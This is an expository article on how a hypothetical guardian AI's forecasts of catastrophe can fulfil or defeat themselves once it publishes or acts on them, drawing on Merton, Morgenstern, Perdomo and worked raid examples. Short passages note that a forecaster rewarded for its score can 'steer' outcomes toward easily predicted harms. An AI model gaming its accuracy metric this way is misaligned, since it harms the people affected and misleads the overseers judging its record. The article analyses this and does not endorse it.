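# Forecasts that a guardian AI's own actions make true or false

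## What a guardian AI is and how its forecasts change what they forecast

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence with the authority to forecast catastrophes and intervene against them, and with limits on whatever else it may do. Writers on the long-term risks of technology have proposed versions of it for more than two decades, often because they worry that small groups or individuals will gain control of weapons that ordinary policing could not intercept in time. Nobody has built one. Like any forecaster with power over events, a guardian could change what it forecasts. When a guardian announces a danger or tries to prevent it, people respond, and the danger grows or shrinks. Some of its forecasts therefore come true or fail because it made them, so its record of hits and misses is not a simple measure of how well it understands the world.

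### The proposals

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Goertzel (2011), gives the most detailed sketch of the idea. His "AI Nanny" would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, connections to surveillance systems across the world, and control of a large force of robots. It would have preprogrammed goals and strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would have to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its other tasks, and within 200 years (a number Goertzel admits he chose for convenience) it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets fewer people with less money do more damage, and that human institutions will increasingly fail to monitor it. In his view, an AI Nanny would be easier to build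 than a vastly superhuman machine with reliably good values, and would give humanity time to work out how to build such a machine safely.

Goertzel conceded that nobody could install a nanny AI when he wrote, but he thought a couple of decades of concerted work might be enough. *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a safe superintelligence. If they are right, the plan saves much less effort than Goertzel supposed.

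Goertzel's design also relies on forecasting in a less obvious place. One of the system's goals is a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of the action in advance. To follow this goal, the system must predict how people would react to something they have not yet heard about. Yet when Goertzel answers the worry that the nanny might overlook a dangerous invention, he compares the system to a clever person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. This comparison leaves out the difficulty that people, unlike chimpanzees, find out what their supervisor expects of them and change their plans accordingly.

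An older proposal requires less foresight. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network, in which a single AI becomes the underlying operating system of the Solar System. People could do as they pleased with the matter they controlled, but if someone tried, in his example, to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail with something like an error message. He argued for a single guardian by analogy with a deck of cards. If every advanced AI founded its own independent domain, most might be good, but one would sooner or later be bent on aggression, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. He left the AI to decide whether the scenario is desirable, since the case for it depends on its predicted consequences.

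Yudkowsky's Sysop can wait for the attempt because it controls everything the attacker might use. A guardian with weaker powers has to act earlier, based on the probability of an attack. The philosopher Bostrom (2019) examined this situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asking what it would take to protect civilisation if a new technology allowed individuals to destroy cities. One answer is his "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers look into whatever the algorithms flag. He calculated that monitoring the entire world population this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. This is only part of a guardian AI, because people still make the decisions.

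Bostrom also mentioned a cruder policy for a world without universal monitoring, which was to lock people up in advance whenever unreliable indicators put the chance that they would attempt a city-destroying act above 1 per cent. He expected that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He gave no verdict on whether the gains from surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers. The incarceration policy is relevant to a guardian AI because an authority acts when a forecast crosses a threshold, and nobody afterwards learns which prisoners would have attempted an attack.

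The forecasting half of the idea is much closer to reality than the guarding half. On 1 December 2026, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the platform Metaculus had trailed ten professional human forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that was not statistically significant. But the programs in the tournament only make forecasts and do not act on them.

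### From forecast to outcome

A guardian AI gathers evidence and forecasts the probability that some event will happen by some date. It may then publish the forecast, or the forecast may leak. It may also act, for instance by sending a police unit, or it may do nothing. People respond to what they have learned or to what has happened to them. The event then happens or doesn't, and somebody compares the outcome with the forecast. If the guardian learns from its record, that comparison shapes its next forecast. The next round begins in a world that the previous one has already changed.

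A *disclosure effect* is a change in the outcome that occurs because people learn the forecast. The standard illustration is a parable from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Merton (1948). In 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the long queue alarms others, and within two days the rumour is true, although the bank had been sound and would otherwise have survived for many years. Whoever started the rumour did nothing else to the bank, so it failed entirely because of what the depositors believed.

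An *intervention effect* is a change in the outcome that occurs because the guardian, or whoever holds the forecast, acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of predictive models that alter their own surroundings, gives the example of software that estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after discharge. A high estimate prompts the staff to arrange preventive follow-up, and the patient stays well. The care changes the outcome even if the patient never sees the estimate.

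In principle, we can separate the two effects by imagining one forecast that everybody reads but nobody has the power to act on, and another that a guardian acts on without telling anyone. Real cases mix them. When police raid a home, for example, the people raided and their neighbours learn that somebody considered those people dangerous. Fybish and Susnjak describe a milder mixture in hospitals, where patients who know that a high-risk label brings extra attention may exaggerate their symptoms to get it, which corrupts the information the software uses.

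Merton held that predictions influence events only in human affairs, because predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He was right about disclosure, but a guardian can also intervene in physical events. With suitable rockets, it could forecast that an asteroid will strike the Earth and then deflect it, making its own forecast false.

The natural point of comparison is the *baseline risk*, the probability of the event if the guardian neither publishes its forecast nor acts on it. For Merton's bank the baseline risk was low, so the rumour was false when it began. This is essential to his definition, in which a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes new behaviour that makes the false idea come true. The prophet can then misleadingly cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called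 a "reign of error".

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, found it too strict to require that the initial belief be false. Suppose that police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back. It may be impossible to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. Biggs argues instead that the crowd would have dispersed without violence if the police had shown restraint, so the initial belief was at least arbitrary, because a different belief would have produced a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the causation and think the belief merely reflected the facts. Under this condition, a guardian that fully understood the effects of its own raids would not itself be the victim of a self-fulfilling prophecy, though officials who read its record might well be. This report uses only the causal part of his definition. A forecast is *self-fulfilling*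 when the response to it brings about the predicted outcome, and *self-defeating* when the response prevents that outcome.

Merton mentioned self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy", and Biggs set them aside for lack of space. A study of guardians needs to cover them, because a guardian that does its job well routinely prevents the harm it warns of, which makes the warning false. The hospital software that predicts readmissions also makes its own warnings false. Fybish and Susnjak compare it with a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. When that estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and turn to supportive care, and the patient dies, as forecast. Both models affect outcomes through the interventions they prompt, so whether their forecasts fail or come true depends on how people respond to a high estimate, not on the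 software itself.

### Forecasts as probabilities

A guardian deals in degrees of risk, so these ideas need a numerical form. If the guardian forecasts an event with probability p, the *reaction function* g gives the event's true probability after everybody, including the guardian, has responded to the forecast. For Halley's comet, g is flat because an astronomer's forecast doesn't change the true probability. For Merton's bank, g rises steeply because a confident public forecast of failure makes failure likely. Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to predictions that change the data they will later face. The machine-learning literature on the subject uses a more general function, which is called a "distribution map" in the notation that Fybish and Susnjak follow. It takes the settings of a predictive model and returns the whole population of data that results from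 using the model. The reaction function does the same for one event and one forecast probability.

A *consistent forecast* is a number p for which g(p) = p, so it is still correct after the world has responded to it. A forecast can be consistent whether it makes the world better or worse.

Two ordinary measures of forecasting skill complete the vocabulary. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events forecast at 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time, and so on for every other number. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. *Squared error* applies to each forecast singly: count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast, and square the difference. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the event has true probability q, the average squared error of a forecast p is

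q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. The term q(1 − q) is the loss from uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed, and it is largest when q is near 1/2. Both measures assume that the forecast does not change q.

### Two armed groups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guardian forecasts the probability that each of several armed groups will attack within the year, and raids any group whose forecast is 0.30 or more. Group A would attack with probability 0.40 if left alone and 0.05 after a raid, perhaps because the raid captures its weapons. Group B would attack with probability 0.10 if left alone but 0.95 after a raid, because force sometimes provokes attacks.

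The guardian forecasts 0.40 for Group A, which is exactly the baseline risk. An informant who exaggerates misleads it into forecasting 0.95 for Group B, more than nine times that group's baseline risk. Both forecasts exceed 0.30, so the guardian raids both groups. We can suppose it does this to a hundred groups like A and a hundred like B, so that chance has less effect on the averages.

| | Groups like A | Groups like B |
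|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of attack after a raid | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Guardian's forecast | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Expected attacks per 100 groups, without raids | 40 | 10 |
| Expected attacks per 100 groups, with raids | 5 | 95 |
| Average squared error, with raids | 0.17 | 0.0475 |

Raids on the 100 groups like A prevented 35 attacks, while raids on the 100 groups like B caused 85. Yet an inspector who checks calibration will conclude that the guardian forecasts badly for groups like A, where it forecast 40 attacks and 5 took place, and perfectly for groups like B, where it forecast 95 and 95 took place. Across all 200 groups there were 100 attacks. There would have been 50 if the guardian had not existed, and 15 if it had raided only the groups like A.

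Reaction functions describe the same facts compactly. For Group A, g(p) is 0.40 when p is below 0.30 and 0.05 otherwise. For Group B, it is 0.10 below the threshold and 0.95 above it. The forecast of 0.95 for B is therefore consistent, but 0.10 would have been too. No forecast for A is consistent.

Squared error is no better a guide than calibration, and in one respect it is odder. The forecasts for groups like B have an average squared error of 0.0475, and those for groups like A have an average of 0.17, more than three times as high. But if the guardian had left the groups like A alone, its forecast of 0.40 would have been exactly right and its average squared error would have been 0.24. The raid makes the forecast wrong but improves its score, because an attack with probability 0.05 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.40, and this lowers the squared error by more than the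 inaccurate forecast raises it.

The inspector could not work backwards from the record to the truth. If five in a hundred raided groups attacked, the groups may have been dangerous and the raids may have worked, or the groups may never have posed more than a 5 percent risk and the raids may have changed nothing. Ninety-five attacks in a hundred would fit Group B, but they would fit equally well a set of fanatics whom no raid could have deterred. Biggs observes that in human conflict, too, enemies sometimes do attack because they are aggressive, which is why people who have provoked an attack so readily mistake it for an unprovoked one. The record would not contradict the guardian's defenders if they wrongly cited the ninety-five attacks as proof of its foresight, as Merton's prophet would, or its critics if they wrongly cited the ninety-five quiet groups like A as proof that it raids harmless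 people.

The difficulty largely disappears for forecasts below 0.30, because the guardian does nothing in response to them. If it also keeps those forecasts to itself, calibration means what it normally means. But skill in that range doesn't guarantee skill above it, where the raids happen and the stakes are highest. To tell the two explanations of the record apart, the inspector would need to know how often groups with forecasts above 0.30 attack when nobody raids them, and the guardian's rule ensures that there are no such groups.

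## Forecasts that prevent what they predict

The guardian's forecast of 0.40 for groups like A was correct until the guardian acted on it. Economists worried about such forecasts long before anybody proposed a guardian AI, and some concluded that nobody could forecast human affairs correctly in public. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, made this case in a 1928 thesis. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace their field to his argument. He argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome, so the forecast no longer fits it. He thought this was true of forecasts about the social world in general but not of forecasts about nature. In a modern example, a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

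Morgenstern also complained that economic samples are small and lack homogeneity, according to a blog post on his thesis, *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020). Better data could partly answer those complaints, but it would not help with self-defeating forecasts. A forecaster's success might make the problem worse, because people respond more strongly to a forecaster with a good record.

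The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who killed his father because of the steps his family took to escape a prophecy. The influence can help cause the event or prevent it. In one of Popper's examples, a prediction that share prices will rise for three days and then fall leads everybody with shares to sell on the third day, so prices fall a day early. Popper thought for a time that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but changed his mind because expectations also influence events in biology. The paper *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the inconsistencies that the effect had created in his work.

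In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises observed that people often consult soothsayers because they hope to avoid the unwelcome events the soothsayers foresee. The builders of a guardian AI would also hope to avoid the harms it warns of, but they would still need some way to tell whether its warnings had been any good.

### Allowing for the effect in advance

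Two replies to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied polls before an election. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because the forecaster keeps it secret, from a public one. They proposed that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can include the response in the forecast.

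In a hypothetical election, a candidate would win 55 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. But some voters side with the underdog, so the candidate loses half a point for every point the published figure is above 50. If a pollster publishes 55, the candidate gets 52.5 and the forecast is wrong, but a forecast of 53.3 is correct because publishing it lowers the vote to 53.3.

The general proof requires only that the reaction function g has no jumps. Let d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast.

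1. At p = 0, d(0) = g(0). A probability is never negative, so d(0) is zero or more.
2. At p = 1, d(1) = g(1) − 1. A probability is never above 1, so d(1) is zero or less.
3. If d is exactly zero at either end, that end is a consistent forecast and the search is over.
4. Otherwise d starts above zero and finishes below it. Since g has no jumps, d has none either, and a function without jumps cannot get from positive to negative without passing through zero.
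5. Wherever d(p) = 0, g(p) = p, and p is a consistent forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same proof as an impossible drawing exercise, which is to join a point on the left side of a square to one on the right without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal. For several quantities at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to higher dimensions. When higher forecasts make the event less likely, as in this section's cases, g slopes downward and can cross the diagonal only once, so only one forecast is consistent.

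Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private prediction, since publishing adds no obstacle in principle. However, Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the election above, if voters trusted the pollster half as much and the candidate lost only a quarter of a point for each published point above 50, the consistent forecast would be 54 instead of 53.3. A correct public forecast can therefore exist without any forecaster being able to find it. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 result by Rothschild, who studied farm prices under similar assumptions. He found that the price settles at its equilibrium with perfect public forecasts but never reaches it with imperfect ones.

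Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more hopeful result. It includes "hermits", people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough hermits and they revise their expectations after each mistake, a forecaster who can predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly, without knowing how many people believe the forecast. But revising expectations this way takes repeated rounds, as in a daily commute, and people facing a catastrophe may not get them.

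Other critics doubted that a consistent forecast has to exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in well-behaved economies where people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. In a 1998 letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. A voter either stays at home or goes to the polls, so a small change in the forecast could flip the choice.

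Barrow's point is right for a forecast of what one person will definitely do, but it is weaker against a forecast of probabilities. A forum post, *Fixed points and free will*, describes a hypothetical agent who reads someone's probabilities for its possible actions and then sets its own. If the agent's probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, some forecast will match the probabilities it leads to, even though the agent still either takes each action or doesn't. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, likewise argued that people who maximise expected utility remain predictable in probabilistic terms even when prophecies affect them. Barrow's objection still holds wherever the probability itself jumps as the forecast changes, as it does when a guardian has a threshold for action.

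### Group A with and without a threshold

With the raid threshold at 0.30, no forecast for a group like A is consistent. A report of 0.40 triggers a raid, which cuts the risk to 0.05, but a report of 0.05 triggers no raid, so the risk stays at 0.40. On a graph, g lies above the diagonal up to 0.30, then drops below it without touching it.

Not all the difficulties lie in private prediction. In this case, the guardian may know both risks exactly and predict its own raids perfectly and still have no correct number to report. Thresholds like this are common. For example, Perdomo notes that school counselors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success falls below a fixed cutoff.

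A guardian that responds by degrees does have a consistent forecast. Let the intensity of the raid rise in a straight line from zero at a forecast of 0.1 to full at 0.5, and assume that the risk falls in proportion to the intensity. Between those two forecasts, the intensity is (p − 0.1)/0.4, and a full raid removes 0.35 of risk, so

g(p) = 0.40 − 0.35 × (p − 0.1)/0.4.

Setting g(p) = p gives 1.875p = 0.4875, so p = 0.26. At that forecast the raid has 40 percent of its full intensity, which reduces the baseline risk of 0.40 by 0.14, to 0.26. If a raid can't be carried out at partial intensity, the guardian can get the same result by fully raiding 40 percent of such groups, chosen at random. The average risk is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.26.

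An official who mistook 0.26 for the group's baseline risk would underestimate that risk by more than a third, and might cancel the raids that reduce it. Out of every hundred groups like A, 26 attack under graded raids, whereas only 5 attack if the guardian raids them all. Harm to bystanders, for example, might justify the gentler policy, but forecast accuracy is a poor reason to choose it. The guardian also needs to know g before it can calculate 0.26, which is harder if it has to learn g by retraining on data that its own raids have altered.

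### Calibration by randomising

If the guardian is unwilling to give up its threshold, it could report a range of probabilities instead of a single one, or choose its forecast at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that random choice is enough for a certain kind of calibration, however abruptly the world responds to the forecast.

His definition of calibration depends on which tests an inspector applies. Each test is a weight c(x, p), which may depend on the known features x of a case and on the forecast p. The inspector multiplies the error y − p by the weight, where the outcome y is 1 or 0, and averages the result over all cases. The forecaster passes if the average is close to zero. If the weight is 1 for every case, the test checks only whether the average forecast equals the average outcome, and Perdomo observes that this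 is all Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had guaranteed. If the weight is 1 for groups in one region and 0 for the rest, the test makes the same comparison for that region alone.

The forecaster begins with n rounds of practice. In each round it commits to a rule for turning features into a forecast, the world responds to the forecast, and an algorithm uses the errors so far to choose the next rule. Afterwards the forecaster keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new case. Perdomo showed that if the algorithm keeps the weighted errors small during practice, they stay small afterwards, and for the best algorithms the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem does not require outcomes to respond continuously to forecasts.

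Perdomo still assumes continuity, but in the tests. To show that suitable algorithms exist, Perdomo uses one called K29, by Vovk and colleagues. For each candidate forecast p, K29 adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts similar to the present case and p. If the total is positive or zero at p = 1, it forecasts 1, and if the total is negative or zero at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches between them for a p at which the total is zero. The search succeeds because the tests have no jumps, so the total has none either. Perdomo's guarantee for K29 therefore covers any finite collection of tests that vary continuously with p.

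Suppose there are 700 groups like Group A, and the guardian reports 0.2999 for 500 of them and 0.3001 for the other 200, chosen at random. It leaves the 500 alone, and 200 of them attack. It raids the other 200, and 10 of them attack. In all, 210 of the 700 groups attack, which is exactly 30 percent. An inspector who rounds forecasts to two decimal places would find that the guardian forecast 0.30 every time and was perfectly calibrated.

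An inspector who separates the forecasts at 0.30 will find attacks by 40 percent of the groups just below it and 5 percent of those just above. The guarantee does not cover this test, because the test's weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. It could not be extended to do so, because whenever the guardian reports some number v for a group like A, the frequency of attacks among the groups that receive v is g(v), which is 0.40 or 0.05 and never v. Perdomo's introduction describes forecasts that pass all bounded tests, but the theorem behind it covers only bounded tests that are continuous in p. This matters for a guardian because the test it fails compares groups it raided with groups it didn't, which is the comparison an inspector would most want to make.

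Even the tests that the randomised forecast passes give little evidence that it is a good forecast. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who passes a suitable set of tests is also "performatively stable", meaning that no rival rule from a chosen class would have had a lower squared error on the data that the forecaster's own forecasts produced. With 210 attacks among the 700 groups, the best single number is 0.30, and an inspector with only this record would see no reason to change it. But the record does not show what would have happened if the guardian had reported something else. The table compares some of the alternatives, using the same invented risks.

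| Forecast for groups like A | Response | Attacks per 100 groups | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.05 | No raids | 40 | 0.36 |
| 0.2999 or 0.3001 at random | Raids on two groups in seven | 30 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.26 | Raids at 40 percent intensity | 26 | 0.19 |
| Always 0.40 | Raids on all groups | 5 | 0.17 |
| Always 0.30 | Raids on all groups | 5 | 0.11 |

A guardian that reported 0.30 for every group would badly overstate the risk, since only 5 percent would attack. Its squared error would still be about half the randomised forecaster's, and 25 fewer groups in every hundred would attack.

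Perdomo's own example is more extreme. The event's true probability is always 0.01 away from the forecast, so no single forecast can be correct. If the forecast p is 0.5 or less, the true probability is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it is p − 0.01. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number passes every continuous test as closely as anyone likes, but has an average squared error of 0.25, which is almost exactly the worst that any forecasting rule can do in this example. A forecaster who always says 0 makes the event happen one time in a hundred, and one who always says 1 makes it happen ninety-nine times in a hundred. Both have a squared error of 0.01, but if the event is a catastrophe, it matters to everyone else which one is used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call scoring well in this way "steering", as opposed to learning.

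### The Ebola projection of 2014

In real cases nobody knows the reaction function, and it's often unclear whether the forecast defeated itself. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if there were no additional interventions or changes in people's behaviour. Correcting for unreported cases raised the projection to 1.4 million. By that date the World Health Organization had counted just under 19,000 cases in the two countries. The official count for the whole epidemic was under 30,000.

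The fair comparison is between the 550,000 and the 19,000, since neither figure is corrected for underreporting. The projection was about 29 times the reported count, but it was a forecast of the baseline. The CDC also published a scenario in which the epidemic would decline and eventually end once about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. The researchers estimated that each month of delay in reaching that level would roughly triple the number of new daily cases at the peak, and they wanted governments to act so that the baseline forecast would not come true.

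It is unclear how much the projection contributed to the outcome. Defenders credit the alarming figure with mobilising governments, but President Obama had announced that he was sending troops to Liberia a week before the CDC published it. New cases in Liberia began to fall within weeks, before most of the American-built treatment units had opened, and Liberians had already begun to change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Some of the gap between projected and actual cases must also come from the projection's assumption that cases would keep multiplying at the same pace for four more months. Nobody can say how many of the missing cases were prevented and how many were never going to occur.

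The condition attached to the projection at least makes the researchers' claim clear. A forecaster who rules out any useful response can't later take credit for one. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The blog post *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* recounts that when food production grew and the famines didn't come, he suggested that his predictions might have helped to create the solution. They may have, but his original forecast had ruled out any such solution.

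### The warning paradox

Everyone who responded to the CDC's forecast wanted to prevent what it projected. In war, the enemy responds too. The intelligence scholars Steve Chan, in a 1979 article on failures of strategic warning, and Richard Betts, in his work on surprise attack, discussed the problem this creates for analysts, often called the warning paradox. An analyst correctly warns that an attack is coming, and the government puts its forces on alert. The enemy notices that it has lost the advantage of surprise and cancels or postpones the attack. The warning now looks like a false alarm, and the government is less likely to listen to the next one.

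Israel's experience in 1973 is a standard example. In the spring, Israeli officials received reports that Egypt would attack in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the alert level and called up some reservists, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war was unlikely. When Egypt did not attack, Zeira appeared to have been right. In early October, with Egyptian and Syrian forces massing at the borders, Zeira's analysts again judged war unlikely. The government ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before both countries attacked.

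The May alert may have deterred an attack, or Egypt may have postponed its plans for other reasons. If the alert was the cause, the warning's deadline determines whether it defeated itself. Israel's response would have made a forecast of war by the end of May false, but not a forecast of war by the end of the year, because Egypt attacked in October. A guardian that counted every quiet month after a raid as a prevented catastrophe would make the same mistake as a government that concluded in June that the danger had passed.

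Israel's enemy could see the mobilisation itself, so it did not need to see any document. A guardian that keeps its forecasts secret but acts on them in public has the same problem. Anyone who knows about the 0.30 threshold can infer that the forecast was at least 0.30 if there is a raid, and lower if there isn't.

### Adversaries who set out to falsify the forecast

Morgenstern's thesis already included an adversary who reasons about the forecast. In a scene he borrowed from Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London towards Dover to escape Professor Moriarty. Holmes predicts that Moriarty will hire a faster train and be waiting at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury. Morgenstern noted that a cleverer Moriarty would have predicted this and stopped at Canterbury too, a still cleverer Holmes would then have stayed on the train, and so on without end.

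In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven used this kind of reasoning to argue that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. He imagined a person whose strongest wish is to do the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts. The predictor has all the relevant facts and laws, and enough time and computing power to work out what the person will do. But the person could have all of these too, and could then repeat the calculation, discover the prediction without being told, and do something else.

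David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that Scriven had no grounds for assuming that the predictor and the avoider could both have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which includes the avoider's calculation of what the predictor will say. For any given avoider there may be a predictor with enough time to finish, and for any given predictor there may be such an avoider, but it doesn't follow that both could finish in the same pair, as Scriven's argument requires. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct, and if only the avoider finishes, there is no prediction to avoid.

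Their reply helps a guardian that has far more computing power than its adversaries and keeps its forecasts secret. It doesn't help once a forecast leaks or a raid reveals it, since the adversary then learns the result without having to compute it.

The guardian can also keep a forecast from defeating itself by forecasting probabilities. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern returned to Holmes and Moriarty in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and assigned values to the possible outcomes. They found that each man does best by choosing at random. Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. The two men then end up in the same place with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a newspaper printed that number before the train left and both men read it, the forecast would still hold, because neither would have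 a reason to change his plans even though they want opposite things.

Holmes only wants to get away, but an adversary who wants to discredit the guardian could attack whenever the published forecast is below 0.5 and hold off otherwise. Such an adversary may be rare, since it could not choose when to strike, but Perdomo's result allows for it because the world may choose each outcome in the practice rounds after seeing the forecast. To pass the continuous tests, the guardian has to keep its forecasts near 0.5, half slightly below and half slightly above. The adversary then attacks half of the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who always says 0.5 without looking at any evidence.

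## Forecasts that bring about what they predict

The guardian had no correct forecast for groups like A, but it has two for groups like B, 0.10 and 0.95. If it forecasts 0.10, it stays away and 10% of these groups attack, whereas if it forecasts 0.95, it raids them and the raids lead 95% to attack. Always reporting 0.10 for these groups would be exactly as well calibrated as always reporting 0.95, but 85 fewer groups in every hundred would attack.

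### Why there can be two correct forecasts

Under a threshold rule, a forecast below the threshold leads to no raid, so it is correct only if it equals the baseline risk. A forecast at or above the threshold leads to a raid, so it is correct only if it equals the risk after a raid. This gives four cases, depending on whether each of these two risks is below the threshold.

| | Risk after a raid is below the threshold | Risk after a raid is at or above the threshold |
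|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk is below the threshold | One consistent forecast: the baseline risk | Two consistent forecasts (Group B) |
| Baseline risk is at or above the threshold | No consistent forecast (Group A) | One consistent forecast: the risk after a raid |

An angry reaction to raids creates the second forecast only if it makes a group dangerous enough to qualify for a raid. If raids raised the risk in groups like B from 0.10 to 0.25, they would do harm, but a forecast of 0.25 would not trigger a raid, so 0.10 would be the only consistent forecast.

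Grading the raids gave Group A a consistent forecast, but it can give Group B a third. Suppose the intensity of the raid rises in a straight line from zero at a forecast of 0.2 to full at 0.6, and the risk rises in proportion. Between those two forecasts,

g(p) = 0.10 + 0.85 × (p − 0.2)/0.4.

Setting g(p) = p gives 1.125p = 0.325, so p is about 0.29. A raid at 22 percent of full intensity then raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.29, as forecast. A reaction function without jumps must cross the diagonal, so at least one consistent forecast exists. A function that slopes upward can cross several times, which gives several consistent forecasts.

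Merton's bank has the same structure without any guardian, since survival and failure are both consistent forecasts. In a 1983 model of such a bank by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, deposit insurance prevents the run because insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Insurance makes survival the only consistent forecast by changing the reaction function, not by improving anybody's forecasting.

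A guardian cannot use tests of accuracy to decide which consistent forecast to report. Better evidence about groups like B wouldn't help, because a guardian that knew the reaction function perfectly would find that 0.10 and 0.95 are both right. The average squared error is lower for the forecast of 0.95 (0.0475) than for the forecast of 0.10 (0.09), but only because squared error again favours the outcome that is easier to predict. If raids raised the risk to 0.90, the scores would tie, and if they raised it to 0.80, the forecast that leaves the groups alone would score better. This would matter a great deal if the predictor were rewarded for its score. A guardian that picks 0.10 because it leads to fewer attacks is judging which outcome is better, and it cannot get that judgement from the forecasting record.

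When several outcomes can each sustain themselves, a public number may settle which one occurs. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) makes this argument about prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. A price lets people coordinate because each knows the others can see it too, and Nechepurenko doubts that accuracy is the right standard for a number with this role. After the presidential debate of June 2024, Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 percent to roughly 50 percent within a day. Nechepurenko suggests that donors and party officials then reacted to the odds as well as to the debate, but does not claim that the market caused their alarm. The paper also cites earlier research that found that public forecasts have mixed effects on behaviour and that commentators often overstate them.

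### The four elements of a self-fulfilling prophecy

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into four elements. Their main illustration is an experiment described in 1968 by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, who gave the children of an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified pupils who were about to "bloom". In fact they had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others.

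1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible. The teachers believed what the researchers told them. The reasons for belief need not involve evidence: people may defer to the predictor, or may work under a procedure that requires them to use the prediction.
2. Somebody employs the prediction, by acting on it or just by relying on it. A teacher who comes to expect more of a child has already employed it.
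3. The prediction concerns something that is sensitive to being treated this way. Children respond to harder exercises and more attention.
4. The predicted outcome occurs because of that sensitivity.

King and Mertens, unlike Merton, do not require the prediction to be false at the start. They also mention a review of the research on teachers' expectations that warns against exaggerating the size of the effect.

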